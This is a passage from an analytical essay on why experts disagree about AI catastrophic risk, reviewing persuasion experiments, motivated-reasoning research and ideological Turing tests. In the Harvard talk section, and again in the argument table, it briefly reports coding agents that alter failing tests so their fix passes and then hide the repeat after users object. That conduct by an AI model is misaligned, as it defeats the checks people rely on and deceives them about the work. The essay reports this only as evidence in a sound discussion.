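After the reading, respondents were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think researchers should be concerned. Neither change was statistically significant. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it did not clearly change their beliefs either.

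Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it exceeded 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. The experts may have changed their views slightly without the survey detecting it.

A single reading session can change the general public's opinions about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether people might lose control of AI was inconclusive. The change in views about society is the most reliable result, because only that question was worded the same way before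 and after the reading. Field's experts probably had firmer opinions than these readers to begin with, and the experts spent only about five minutes on their text.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he argued that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that training gives them only rough substitutes for the goals their developers want. One of his examples was a coding agent that is told to fix a program and instead changes the tests the program is failing. When the user objects, it apologises and sometimes does the same thing again but hides it better.

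The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. He asked, for instance, whether language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report anonymous polls taken before and after the event. Attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both polls. Their average estimate, taking the middle of each range, rose from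 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
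| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all.)

The figure for experts comes from two people. Both would have moved down a quarter of the time by chance alone, so this is hardly evidence that the event reassured experts. The trend across the whole audience is much stronger.

Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, especially if they had known little beforehand. Those whose estimates rose tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that attendees had genuinely updated their beliefs, but we would also expect it from people who had just heard one side argue its case at length.

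### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field asked the experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which is too low. For "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems more capable than people, the figures were 23% and 58%.

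Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts were also less concerned. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to the main safety considerations differs.

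A correlation of −0.23 is too weak to support that conclusion. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and a handful of safety researchers could produce most of the correlation. They know the vocabulary through their work, and they rated the claim that the risks are overstated at 1.57, far lower than everyone else did. All nine of their averages in the table are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were seven of them. If they averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale and everyone else averaged about 1.1, the gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to opinions within either group.

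People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Instrumental convergence is the main reason for expecting advanced AI to resist being switched off, and 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. Many of them must have accepted the idea without knowing the term well.

Concern may also lead to knowledge, since someone who becomes worried about AI is likely to read about it and learn the terms, and may make a career of it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger survey of AI researchers. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or a comparable disaster a median probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Discussing a related result, Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are concerned. On a broader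 question about AI's long-run effects, both groups gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5%.

Research on other risks makes it plausible that learning about a danger could either raise or lower concern. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* reports that people who were more worried about climate change before a simulation learned more from it about the effects of warming, and that learning more was associated with a greater sense of urgency. But in *Radiation knowledge, risk literacy, and concern about heritable effects*, a survey of people in Fukushima and Tokyo, those who knew more about radiation were less concerned that it would harm later generations. The direction presumably depends on how dangerous the risk is, and the two camps in the AI debate disagree about that.

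Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so skeptics can likewise argue that these respondents are worried because they don't understand the technology. Many researchers seem to believe something like this. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Anyone who accepts Field's other correlation as evidence that ignorance causes skepticism should take this one equally seriously as evidence that ignorance causes concern.

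Randomly assigning people to learn the arguments can test whether learning them changes concern, and Field's reading experiment did this on a small scale. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of low concern, Russell's excerpt should have raised concern most among people new to the ideas. Field's published results don't settle this because they compare the changes by text, not by familiarity. At Harvard, newcomers' views did change most, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. But the people who knew little were no less worried than the others beforehand, and by the end of the evening they were more worried than the experts. This may be specific to that audience, since people who knew little about AI risk and weren't worried about it had little reason to attend.

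### When experts do not move

Field suggests that people may be "defensive" and find it hard to update their beliefs. The survey did not measure defensiveness, and we would also expect small changes from anyone who already knew the arguments. Some written comments support this second explanation. One respondent dismissed the text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared its forecasts to Ray Kurzweil's older predictions based on the growth of computing power. Both had evidently met this kind of argument before, but they may have judged it unfairly the first time, or may be using an old objection to avoid thinking about a new version.

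The pattern at Harvard is equally ambiguous. Prior knowledge of the arguments would explain the table well, but so would newcomers deferring to a confident speaker and experts protecting views they have defended in public. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so the talk itself might have affected the answers. People it impressed might have concluded that they had known little before, while people it left unmoved might have decided that they already knew the arguments.

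Neither study can measure asymmetric updating, because both mainly gave people arguments for one side. None of Field's texts argued that AI is safe. Kestin raised objections, but the book's author was there to answer them. A skeptic who stayed at 5% in either study might also have stayed there after an equally strong reassuring argument, and a concerned attendee who moved up might have moved down just as readily after hearing one.

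### Volunteers, social pressure and coarse answers

Both samples were self-selected. About 10% of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The listing for the book talk, Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), gave the book's subtitle as "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". Unsurprisingly, the median attendee arrived with an estimate between 40% and 60%, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. The talk supported what much of the audience already believed, so their upward moves are poor evidence of open-mindedness or of how a skeptical audience would have reacted.

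Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they thought it was expected of them. The polls were anonymous, which should have reduced this pressure. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling survey respondents what the researchers hoped to find barely changed their answers. But that result may not apply to people who have just spent an hour in a hall with a speaker arguing that everyone may die. Soares was also a co-author of the study, and he had an obvious interest in finding that his talk worked.

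The answer scales would have hidden many changes, particularly among skeptics. At Harvard, someone who went from 0.1% to 4% would have multiplied their odds by more than 40 and still chosen "under 5%" both times. When each answer is treated as the midpoint of its range, a move from the lowest range to the next counts as 10 percentage points, half as much as a move from 40–60% to 60–80%, even though it is twice as large in log-odds. Field's scale records agreement instead of probability, so it cannot show how far a Bayesian should have moved.

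### What a two-sided version would need

A better experiment would first record each person's probability, as any number they chose, to establish who belonged to which camp. It would also ask which arguments they already knew, preferably by having them explain a few. Everyone would then read one argument for concern and one against it, in random order, and give a new estimate after each. Random order matters because people may pay less attention to the second text, or correct for having moved too far after the first.

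The two arguments would have to be equally strong. Suppose the alarming one has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the reassuring one a ratio of 1/2. A fair-minded skeptic who started at 2% would finish at 2%, whichever argument came first. A skeptic who counted the alarming argument at only 1.5 would finish at 1.5%. A concerned participant who started at 40% and discounted the reassuring argument to the same degree, counting it at 2/3, would finish at 47%. These last two participants would have moved further apart after reading the same balanced pair of texts, but neither would have changed their answer on the Harvard scale.

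People with no settled view could judge whether the arguments on each side were equally strong. The arguments should also match in type, length, novelty and their authors' standing. If the case for concern were a long chain of theory and the case against it came from historical data, a skeptic who distrusts theory on principle would shift their view in the same direction as a biased skeptic.

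## Rating the other side's arguments

Researchers can test for disconfirmation bias, the tendency to scrutinise arguments against one's view harder than arguments for it, and to rate them weaker. They give people arguments for and against a view those people hold, ask how strong each argument is, and treat the gap between the ratings as a measure of bias. They can use this method even when nobody changes their mind.

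This measure could be useful in the AI debate, where estimates of the risk barely change and ratings might reveal motivated reasoning that the estimates don't. Field's AI experts each rated only one text, so their ratings cannot show a gap. Most of what psychologists know about the measure comes from research on political opinions.

### An experiment on the death penalty

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the standard experiment in 1979, in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. From 151 Stanford undergraduates they picked 48 with firm and consistent opinions on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. All 48 read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

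One of the studies tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The experimenters varied which method supported which conclusion, so a preference for one method cannot explain the results. Students first saw only a study's main finding and reported how it had changed their opinion. They then read the details, including critics' objections and the researchers' replies, rated the study from −8 to 8, and reported again how their opinion had changed.

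The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, reprint the original averages. In this table, a positive change means more support for the death penalty.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change after the bare finding of deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
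| Reported change after the bare finding of none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after the details of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after the details of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Each camp found the study on its own side more convincing, by 3.2 points among supporters and 2.2 among opponents. Each also rated that study as better conducted. Opponents gave low scores in general, about zero even for the study that agreed with them.

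Immediately after seeing a finding, both camps reported moving in the direction it pointed, though further when it supported their existing view. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters said that both studies had made them more favourable to the death penalty, including the one that found no deterrent effect. Opponents said that both had made them less favourable. The two camps reported ending up further apart after reading the same mixed evidence, which psychologists call polarisation.

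### Gaps among the knowledgeable and committed

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) looked more closely at how people evaluate arguments they dislike. Taber and Lodge ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 262 political science students. They suspected that earlier researchers had used arguments too bland to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from real campaigners such as the National Rifle Association. They edited the arguments to similar length and difficulty and tried them out on other students. On average, students rated the two sides' arguments as equally strong.

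Each participant rated four arguments for a policy and four against it, from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told participants to set their feelings aside and warned that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. The ratings still followed participants' opinions. The table shows how much the balance of ratings (arguments for minus arguments against) differed between a complete opponent and a complete supporter of the policy, as a share of the whole scale. Zero would mean that opinions made no difference.

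| Topic | Everyone | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest opinions | Strongest opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | 0.42 | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Gun control, first experiment | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Affirmative action, second experiment | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gun control, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

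The gap was statistically reliable in every row for the most knowledgeable students and for those with the strongest opinions. It was reliable for the least knowledgeable students and those with the weakest opinions only on gun control in the first experiment. Each of these thirds contained only about 20 people, so the exact figures mean little.

A computer secretly timed the students as they read. On average they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, but knowledgeable and committed students spent 4 to 7 seconds longer, or 25–50% more time. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list their thoughts about four of the arguments. Students listed many more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of these were objections. Despite the instructions, some students simply wrote that they didn't like the argument.

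The same students had also chosen what to read on the other topic. They could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that made it, and the most knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

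These results look like disconfirmation bias, and AI experts are presumably more knowledgeable and committed than any of these students. But someone who knows a subject well also knows more of the genuine objections to a bad argument and needs a few seconds to recall them. How long someone took and what thoughts they listed can't show whether their objections were good.

### People who rate by their beliefs but still update

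Later researchers have repeatedly found the rating gap, but polarisation has been much harder to reproduce. In Taber and Lodge's study, the most knowledgeable third of students held opinions about 27% more extreme after rating the arguments on affirmative action than before. Students who rated the arguments most lopsidedly also polarised, while those who rated them even-handedly did not.

Other researchers have mostly found polarisation only when they asked people to describe their own change of mind, as Lord and colleagues did. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) observed it in reported changes of opinion on capital punishment. According to Guess and Coppock, nobody who repeated the 1979 experiment has found it by comparing opinions measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that moderate opinions sometimes become extreme after mixed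 evidence, but not often. They suspected that simply thinking about the topic produces the change. Taber and Lodge could not rule this out because they had no comparison group that thought about affirmative action without reading the arguments.

Guess and Coppock's own version of the experiment shows how misleading the original design was. In 2014 they gave 118 people online the same mixed evidence as in 1979. Supporters of the death penalty again found the study that supported their view more convincing, by 4.1 points, as did opponents, by 2.2. Both sides again reported moving further apart. But Guess and Coppock had also randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. When they compared these groups, both supporters and opponents had moved toward the evidence they read. When people are asked how their opinion has changed, they may partly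 be restating their opinion.

Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, measured argument ratings and changes of mind in the same people. They asked 124 students for their opinions on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. Each student then read six arguments on each of three issues. On one issue all six arguments supported a policy, on another all six opposed one, and on the third they were evenly split. The other three issues served as a baseline.

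The students rated arguments that agreed with their beliefs more highly than arguments that didn't, and the difference was larger for students with more extreme opinions. Yet they moved towards the policy after reading arguments for it, away from it after reading arguments against it, and hardly at all after reading a mixture. Bardolph and Coulson found no sign that the effect of the arguments depended on which side a student had started on. Students tended to move towards the position of an argument they rated highly, even if they had disagreed with it beforehand.

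This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, but the test is loose because nobody knew the correct likelihood ratios. The students could have moved in the right direction by the wrong amount. A sample of 124 may also have been too small to detect a modest asymmetry between welcome and unwelcome arguments. But a student's low rating for an argument was clearly a poor predictor of whether it would affect them.

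Contrary evidence rarely seems to make people more confident in their original belief. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) describes five experiments by Wood and Porter that found no case of this across 52 political topics and more than 10,000 participants.

### Parapsychologists and their critics

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler tested scientists, who have more practice than undergraduates at judging evidence. In his first experiment, advanced graduate students in the sciences read background material that led them to expect a particular answer to a made-up question. They then gave higher marks to research reports that agreed with this expectation, especially if the background material had been strong. The students had little stake in a made-up question, so they probably favored those reports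 because of what they believed, not what they wanted to be true.

Koehler's second experiment involved working scientists on both sides of a real and bitter dispute. He asked parapsychologists, who study supposed psychic powers, and organised critics of their field to judge reports of research on extrasensory perception, some of which supported its existence and some of which did not. Each group thought better of the reports that supported its side, and the gap was larger among the critics.

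In both experiments the gap was wider for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific points, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Scientists marked down reports they disagreed with more than they could justify in detail. This might suggest bias, but a person can also have good reason to think a study is flawed before finding the flaw.

The critics' larger gap does not show that they were more biased than the parapsychologists. If the critics thought psychic powers were almost impossible, and the parapsychologists thought they were only probable, a positive result would have surprised the critics more than a negative result would have surprised the parapsychologists. Koehler considered such gaps defensible on Bayesian grounds, but he also gave reasons against letting scientists judge evidence this way.

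### Doubting a study because of its conclusion

Alexander defends the critics' position in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), an essay on his former blog, Slate Star Codex. He argues that parapsychologists produce experimental evidence about as easily as other scientists do, and that it meets the usual standards. If psychic powers don't exist, those standards must let through a great many false results. The argument works only for readers who are already confident that psychic powers don't exist, and they are using that confidence to judge the methods. On the other side, Williams objects in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?* that skeptics nearly always demand a special standard for psychic research and leave it unclear what that standard is. AI researchers concerned about catastrophe could make the same complaint when skeptics ask for extraordinary evidence.

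Tappin and Gadsby borrow a more everyday example from the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green. A manager has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen colleagues and concluded that the employee is doing badly. One more colleague then says that the employee is excellent. The manager has no independent reason to distrust this colleague, but can sensibly conclude that the colleague is a poor judge or saw the employee on an unusually good day.

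A numerical example shows how far this defence goes. Suppose one person is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder and another puts the probability at 10%. A new study finds no deterrent effect. Both think there is a 50% chance that the study is reliable. A reliable study would get the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one would get it 50% of the time.

The study had a 30% chance of finding no deterrence if the death penalty does deter murder (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5), and a 70% chance if it does not. Both people should therefore multiply their odds on deterrence by 3/7. They should also reconsider how likely the study is to be reliable. The believer thinks a reliable study had only an 18% chance of reaching this conclusion (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 50% for an unreliable one. The doubter thinks a reliable study had an 82% chance of reaching it.

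| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of deterrence before | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of deterrence after | 79.4% | 4.5% |
| Probability that the study is reliable, before | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the study is reliable, after | 26.5% | 62.1% |

The two people now disagree sharply about the study's quality, although neither is biased. Both have moved towards its conclusion by the same amount in log-odds. If a second, independent study of the same kind found that the death penalty does deter murder, they would return to 90% and 10%. The example reproduces Bardolph and Coulson's main results, which were a large gap in ratings and no polarisation.

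The defence allows people to use their prior to judge a study's reliability, but they must not then use that judgement to decide how far to update on the study's finding. Suppose the believer, who starts at 90%, decides that the study is only 26.5% likely to be reliable and updates using that figure. The study would then have a 60.6% chance of being right, and the believer would fall only to 85.4% instead of 79.4%. The believer would have counted the unwelcome conclusion twice, first to mark down the study and then to reduce the weight of its finding. If the believer also counts a welcome study as 62.1% reliable, reading one study on each side will take them from 90% to 94.6%. A doubter who makes the same mistake will fall from 10% to 5.4%.

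The same mixed evidence has now moved their views further apart. Taber and Lodge have this kind of error in mind when they point out that Bayesian updating requires people to keep new evidence separate from their priors. They also have some sympathy for the students in their experiments, since an opinion someone has thought hard about may deserve more trust than a political opponent's latest argument. A rating alone cannot show whether a person has made the mistake, because an honest Bayesian and one who counts the conclusion twice would give the study the same score. Tappin and Gadsby call much of this kind of evidence "symmetrically undiagnostic", meaning that it neither supports nor undermines the view that people are roughly Bayesian.

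### A fair list of arguments about AI risk

A rating study of AI experts would need a list of arguments that both camps accept as fair. If the researchers chose the arguments, a skeptic who rated the case for concern as weak might be right about the version on the list. Each camp should choose its own arguments, since it knows which ones persuade its members. The other camp could challenge misleading wording but should have no say in which arguments go on the list. The participants in the 2023 debate have already named their three best arguments, and their opponents mostly named the same ones.

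As in a two-sided reading experiment, the two sets of arguments would also have to be about equally strong. Finding neutral people to judge their strength would be harder than it was for gun control, because people who would notice a technical mistake usually have an opinion on AI already. Students with no opinion may miss such mistakes. Scientists from other fields might be a reasonable compromise if they had time to look things up.

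The list should also pair arguments of the same kind. These examples all come from the debates and talks described earlier.

| Kind of argument | For a high risk | For a low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | AI systems with very different goals would all want resources and avoid being switched off | Extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time |
| History | Many large mammals died out after people arrived | Prophecies of doom have a long record of failure |
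| Present AI systems | Coding agents sometimes cheat on tests and hide it | Language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing |
| Human responses | Commercial pressure makes developers careless | Governments and the public react as a threat grows |

Pairs like these would test whether skeptics who say they distrust theory give low marks to both theoretical arguments. A skeptic who marked down only the alarming one would need another reason for doing so, which might be a good one. The same applies to a concerned expert who accepts the comparison with large mammals but rejects every reassuring comparison from history.

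Researchers would also have to specify what each argument is supposed to prove. The rational defence of a rating gap depends on how confident someone is in the conclusion, and the median concerned participant in 2023 initially put the probability of catastrophe at only 25%. Under the assumptions of the death penalty example, this person should consider a source predicting catastrophe 37.5% likely to be reliable and a source predicting safety 58.3% likely. For a skeptic at 0.1%, the figures are 16.8% and 64.3%. Skeptics could therefore justify a large rating gap because catastrophe would surprise them, but a concerned expert at 25% could not use this defence to justify rating flat predictions of catastrophe above predictions of safety. However, most arguments for concern conclude only that the risk is serious, and someone at 25% may be almost certain of that.

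Even with a perfect list of arguments, ratings would only measure how good people think the arguments are, not how much the arguments change their views. An expert can rate an argument as excellent without changing their view because they took it into account years ago. People can also accept an argument's premises and still reject its conclusion, as the skeptic Blake seemed to do in the 2023 debate.

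It would help to ask experts how much each argument should move someone who has never heard it, and what their own estimate would be if they had never heard it. A skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and thinks an argument should multiply a newcomer's odds by 4 ought to say that their own estimate would be about 0.025% without it. If the skeptic praised the argument but said their estimate would be 0.1% either way, the praise would probably be just politeness. Concerned experts could answer the same questions about reassuring arguments. This would check whether experts' estimates fit their ratings, although a consistent expert could still have biased ratings.

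### Whether small biases compound

A small rating gap might matter more if bias also enters at other stages of reasoning. In the Alignment Forum essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026) argues that it does, and that many modest biases multiply into a large one. Seth Herd is a former cognitive neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment and has put the chance of doom at around 50%. In the essay, Herd accuses neither camp in particular.

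Herd considers four stages of reasoning: choosing how to frame a question, selecting evidence, rating it and remembering it. Bias can enter each stage from a person's own mind and from the people they trust. Herd assigns a factor to each source of bias, multiplies the factors, and reduces the product somewhat because the biases will not always favor the same conclusion. The result for a typical thinker is 6.6, which would raise confidence in a belief from the 50% it deserves to 86%. A very careful thinker would reach 58%, and a careless one in an echo chamber 97%.

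Rating bias contributes little to these totals. Herd estimates from experiments that people rate congenial evidence about 12% higher, so uses a factor of 1.12 for each of the two sources. On their own, these would raise a belief only from 50% to 56%. Selecting evidence has a much larger effect. Its factors of 1.9 and 2 account for about 60% of the typical thinker's total on a logarithmic scale. Herd calls the factors for framing a "pure wild guess" and describes the social ones as very rough.

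Converting the experiments into factors is also questionable. We can't infer how far someone's odds will move from half a point on a seven-point scale, and Bardolph and Coulson's students showed a clear rating gap without any detectable bias in their updating. The factor of 1.9 comes from a review of experiments in which people were nearly twice as likely to choose congenial reading, but the size of the resulting bias also depends on how strong the articles are. Suppose someone reads four articles for their view and two against it. If each article deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the two extra articles multiply the odds by 1.1, and if each deserves a ratio of 2, they multiply the odds by 4.

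Herd acknowledges that experts usually know the main arguments already, but suggests that they select which ones to take seriously. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether an expert has done this or has considered an argument and found it weak. One reader of the essay similarly argued that someone who has already rejected a hundred arguments against a position can reasonably expect less of the next one.

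Even if we take Herd's figures at face value, bias could explain too little or too much of the disagreement, depending on which kind of thinker we assume the experts to be. Two typical thinkers who started from the same evidence with opposite biases would end up with odds that differ by a factor of about 44. For two people in opposite echo chambers, the factor would be about 2,000. The two camps' median estimates at the end of the 2023 debate, 0.12% and 20%, differ in odds by a factor of about 200.

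Herd acknowledges that the numbers are uncertain and defends only the general claim that biases compound. The death penalty example gives that claim some support. The believer who counted an unwelcome conclusion twice went from 90% to 94.6% after one study on each side. Their added confidence will make the next unwelcome study look even less reliable to them, and a second pair of studies will take them to 97.4%. An honest Bayesian would still be at 90%. To detect this among AI experts, researchers would need to track how the same people judge successive arguments. Herd knows of no study that has measured the combined effect of bias across all these stages.

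## Stating the other side's case: ideological Turing tests

Someone who rates an opponent's argument as weak may be rating a caricature of it. An ideological Turing test checks whether the person can state the opposing view so well that its holders accept the statement as one of their own.

The name comes from Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge talks to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics in a post on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had told an interviewer that liberals could explain what conservatives think but that conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suspected that among people with doctorates in social science, libertarians could explain liberal views better than liberals could explain libertarian ones, because they all have to learn the standard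 arguments for government intervention and few study libertarianism.

Caplan proposed an experiment to test whether he or Krugman could better pass as a member of the other side. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Random guessing would identify the impostor one time in six. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more readers than Krugman would.

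Caplan also argued that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. This would not settle much in the AI debate, because each camp seems to include people who can explain the other's case.

### Hawks and doves

Dawes, Singer and Lemons had run a similar experiment in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Caplan described it in a later post for Econlib (2013), quoting a summary by the psychologist Clark McCauley. The researchers asked students who supported the war (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) to write statements that a typical campus hawk would endorse, and others that a typical campus dove would endorse. Other hawks then judged the hawk statements, and other doves judged the dove statements.

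Hawks rejected 16 of the doves' 40 imitations as too extreme, along with 11 of 40 statements by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the hawks' 40 imitations and 8 of 40 statements by fellow doves. The doves therefore seem to have exaggerated their opponents' views more than the hawks did, although a difference of five statements in 40 could easily be chance. Because the hawks also rejected more than a quarter of their own side's statements, the number of rejected imitations would have been misleading without this comparison.

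Dawes and colleagues saw two possible explanations for the exaggeration. People may find moderate opinions harder to take in and remember, or they may exaggerate an opponent's position to make it easier to dismiss. Only the second involves a motive, and the counts fit both. A reader of Caplan's post suggested a third. The students whom doves thought of as hawks may not have been the ones who called themselves hawks, so the doves could have accurately described the people they had in mind.

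### Brexit, vaccines and veganism

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into a standard measure. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of three British disputes: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each writer imagined chatting with someone on their own side and gave three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for the other side. This produced 1,200 arguments on each topic.

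A separate group of 1,200 people, 200 from each camp, rated the arguments without knowing who wrote them. Each person read 60 arguments and marked their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, so every argument received ten ratings from each side.

Before the rating, Brand and colleagues put all the arguments into the first person and removed insults. One writer had described opponents of vaccination as idiots who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This editing was necessary for blind rating, but it also removed evidence of contempt, which could help anyone looking for a motive.

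An imitation passed the absolute criterion if someone who really held the view rated it 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree"). It passed the relative criterion if its rating was at least as high as the average rating that holders of the view gave their own side's arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| View | Imitators | Average rating, genuine | Average rating, imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
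|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | Non-vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against veganism | Vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For Covid vaccines | Opponents | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against Covid vaccines | Supporters | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | Remainers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Against Brexit | Leavers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

(Both averages for genuine vaccine arguments round to 6, the absolute threshold, so the 49% and 54% in the fourth row ought to match.)

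By the absolute criterion, vegans look much worse than non-vegans at imitating the other side. But non-vegans were also lukewarm about their own side's real arguments, and agreed slightly more with arguments for veganism. A vegan's imitation needed a rating of only 4, "neither agree nor disagree", to do as well as a real non-vegan's argument. People who have never thought much about their position are poor judges of an imitation, and some AI skeptics may be in the same situation.

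Brand and colleagues leave open whether a pass rate of 54% is good or bad, but the average ratings are easier to interpret. Imitations scored lower than genuine arguments on every topic, by about a quarter of a point or less on veganism and Brexit and by 0.6 to 0.75 points on vaccines. Most people could therefore give reasons that their opponents found nearly as agreeable as those from their own side. However, people could do well on the task by knowing the other side's most common reasons, which may not be its best ones.

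The writers on Brexit and veganism had also said whether their opponents had good reasons and whether they were ignorant, irrational or immoral. Brand and colleagues report that those who passed judged their opponents less harshly. On Brexit the difference was tiny, with 41% of those who passed denying that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute criterion denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%.

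The large difference on veganism probably arose because most people who passed the absolute criterion were non-vegans and most who failed were vegans. Vegans are more likely to think their opponents immoral, since many became vegan for moral reasons. Once the criterion is adjusted for how non-vegans rate their own side's arguments, passing has almost no link to thinking well of one's opponents.

Writers who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass. On vaccines, those who reported more of these discussions did slightly worse. The self-reports were rough, but they are a reason not to assume that people who have often argued with the other side can state its case.

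### Democrats and Republicans

In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols describe testing whether people could tell real Democrats and Republicans from impostors. In 2019 they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the prompts at random, so about half of the writers had to lie, and promised a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling real ones from fakes.

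The readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fakes, even with statements supposedly from their own party. A statistical model sorted about 70% of the statements correctly, and a later version did better, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways the readers missed.

Strong partisans imitated the other side as convincingly as moderates did. If wanting to reject a view made people unable to describe it, the most committed should have done worst. The result suggests that people can fiercely oppose a view and still know it well, at least when they can earn money by describing it accurately.

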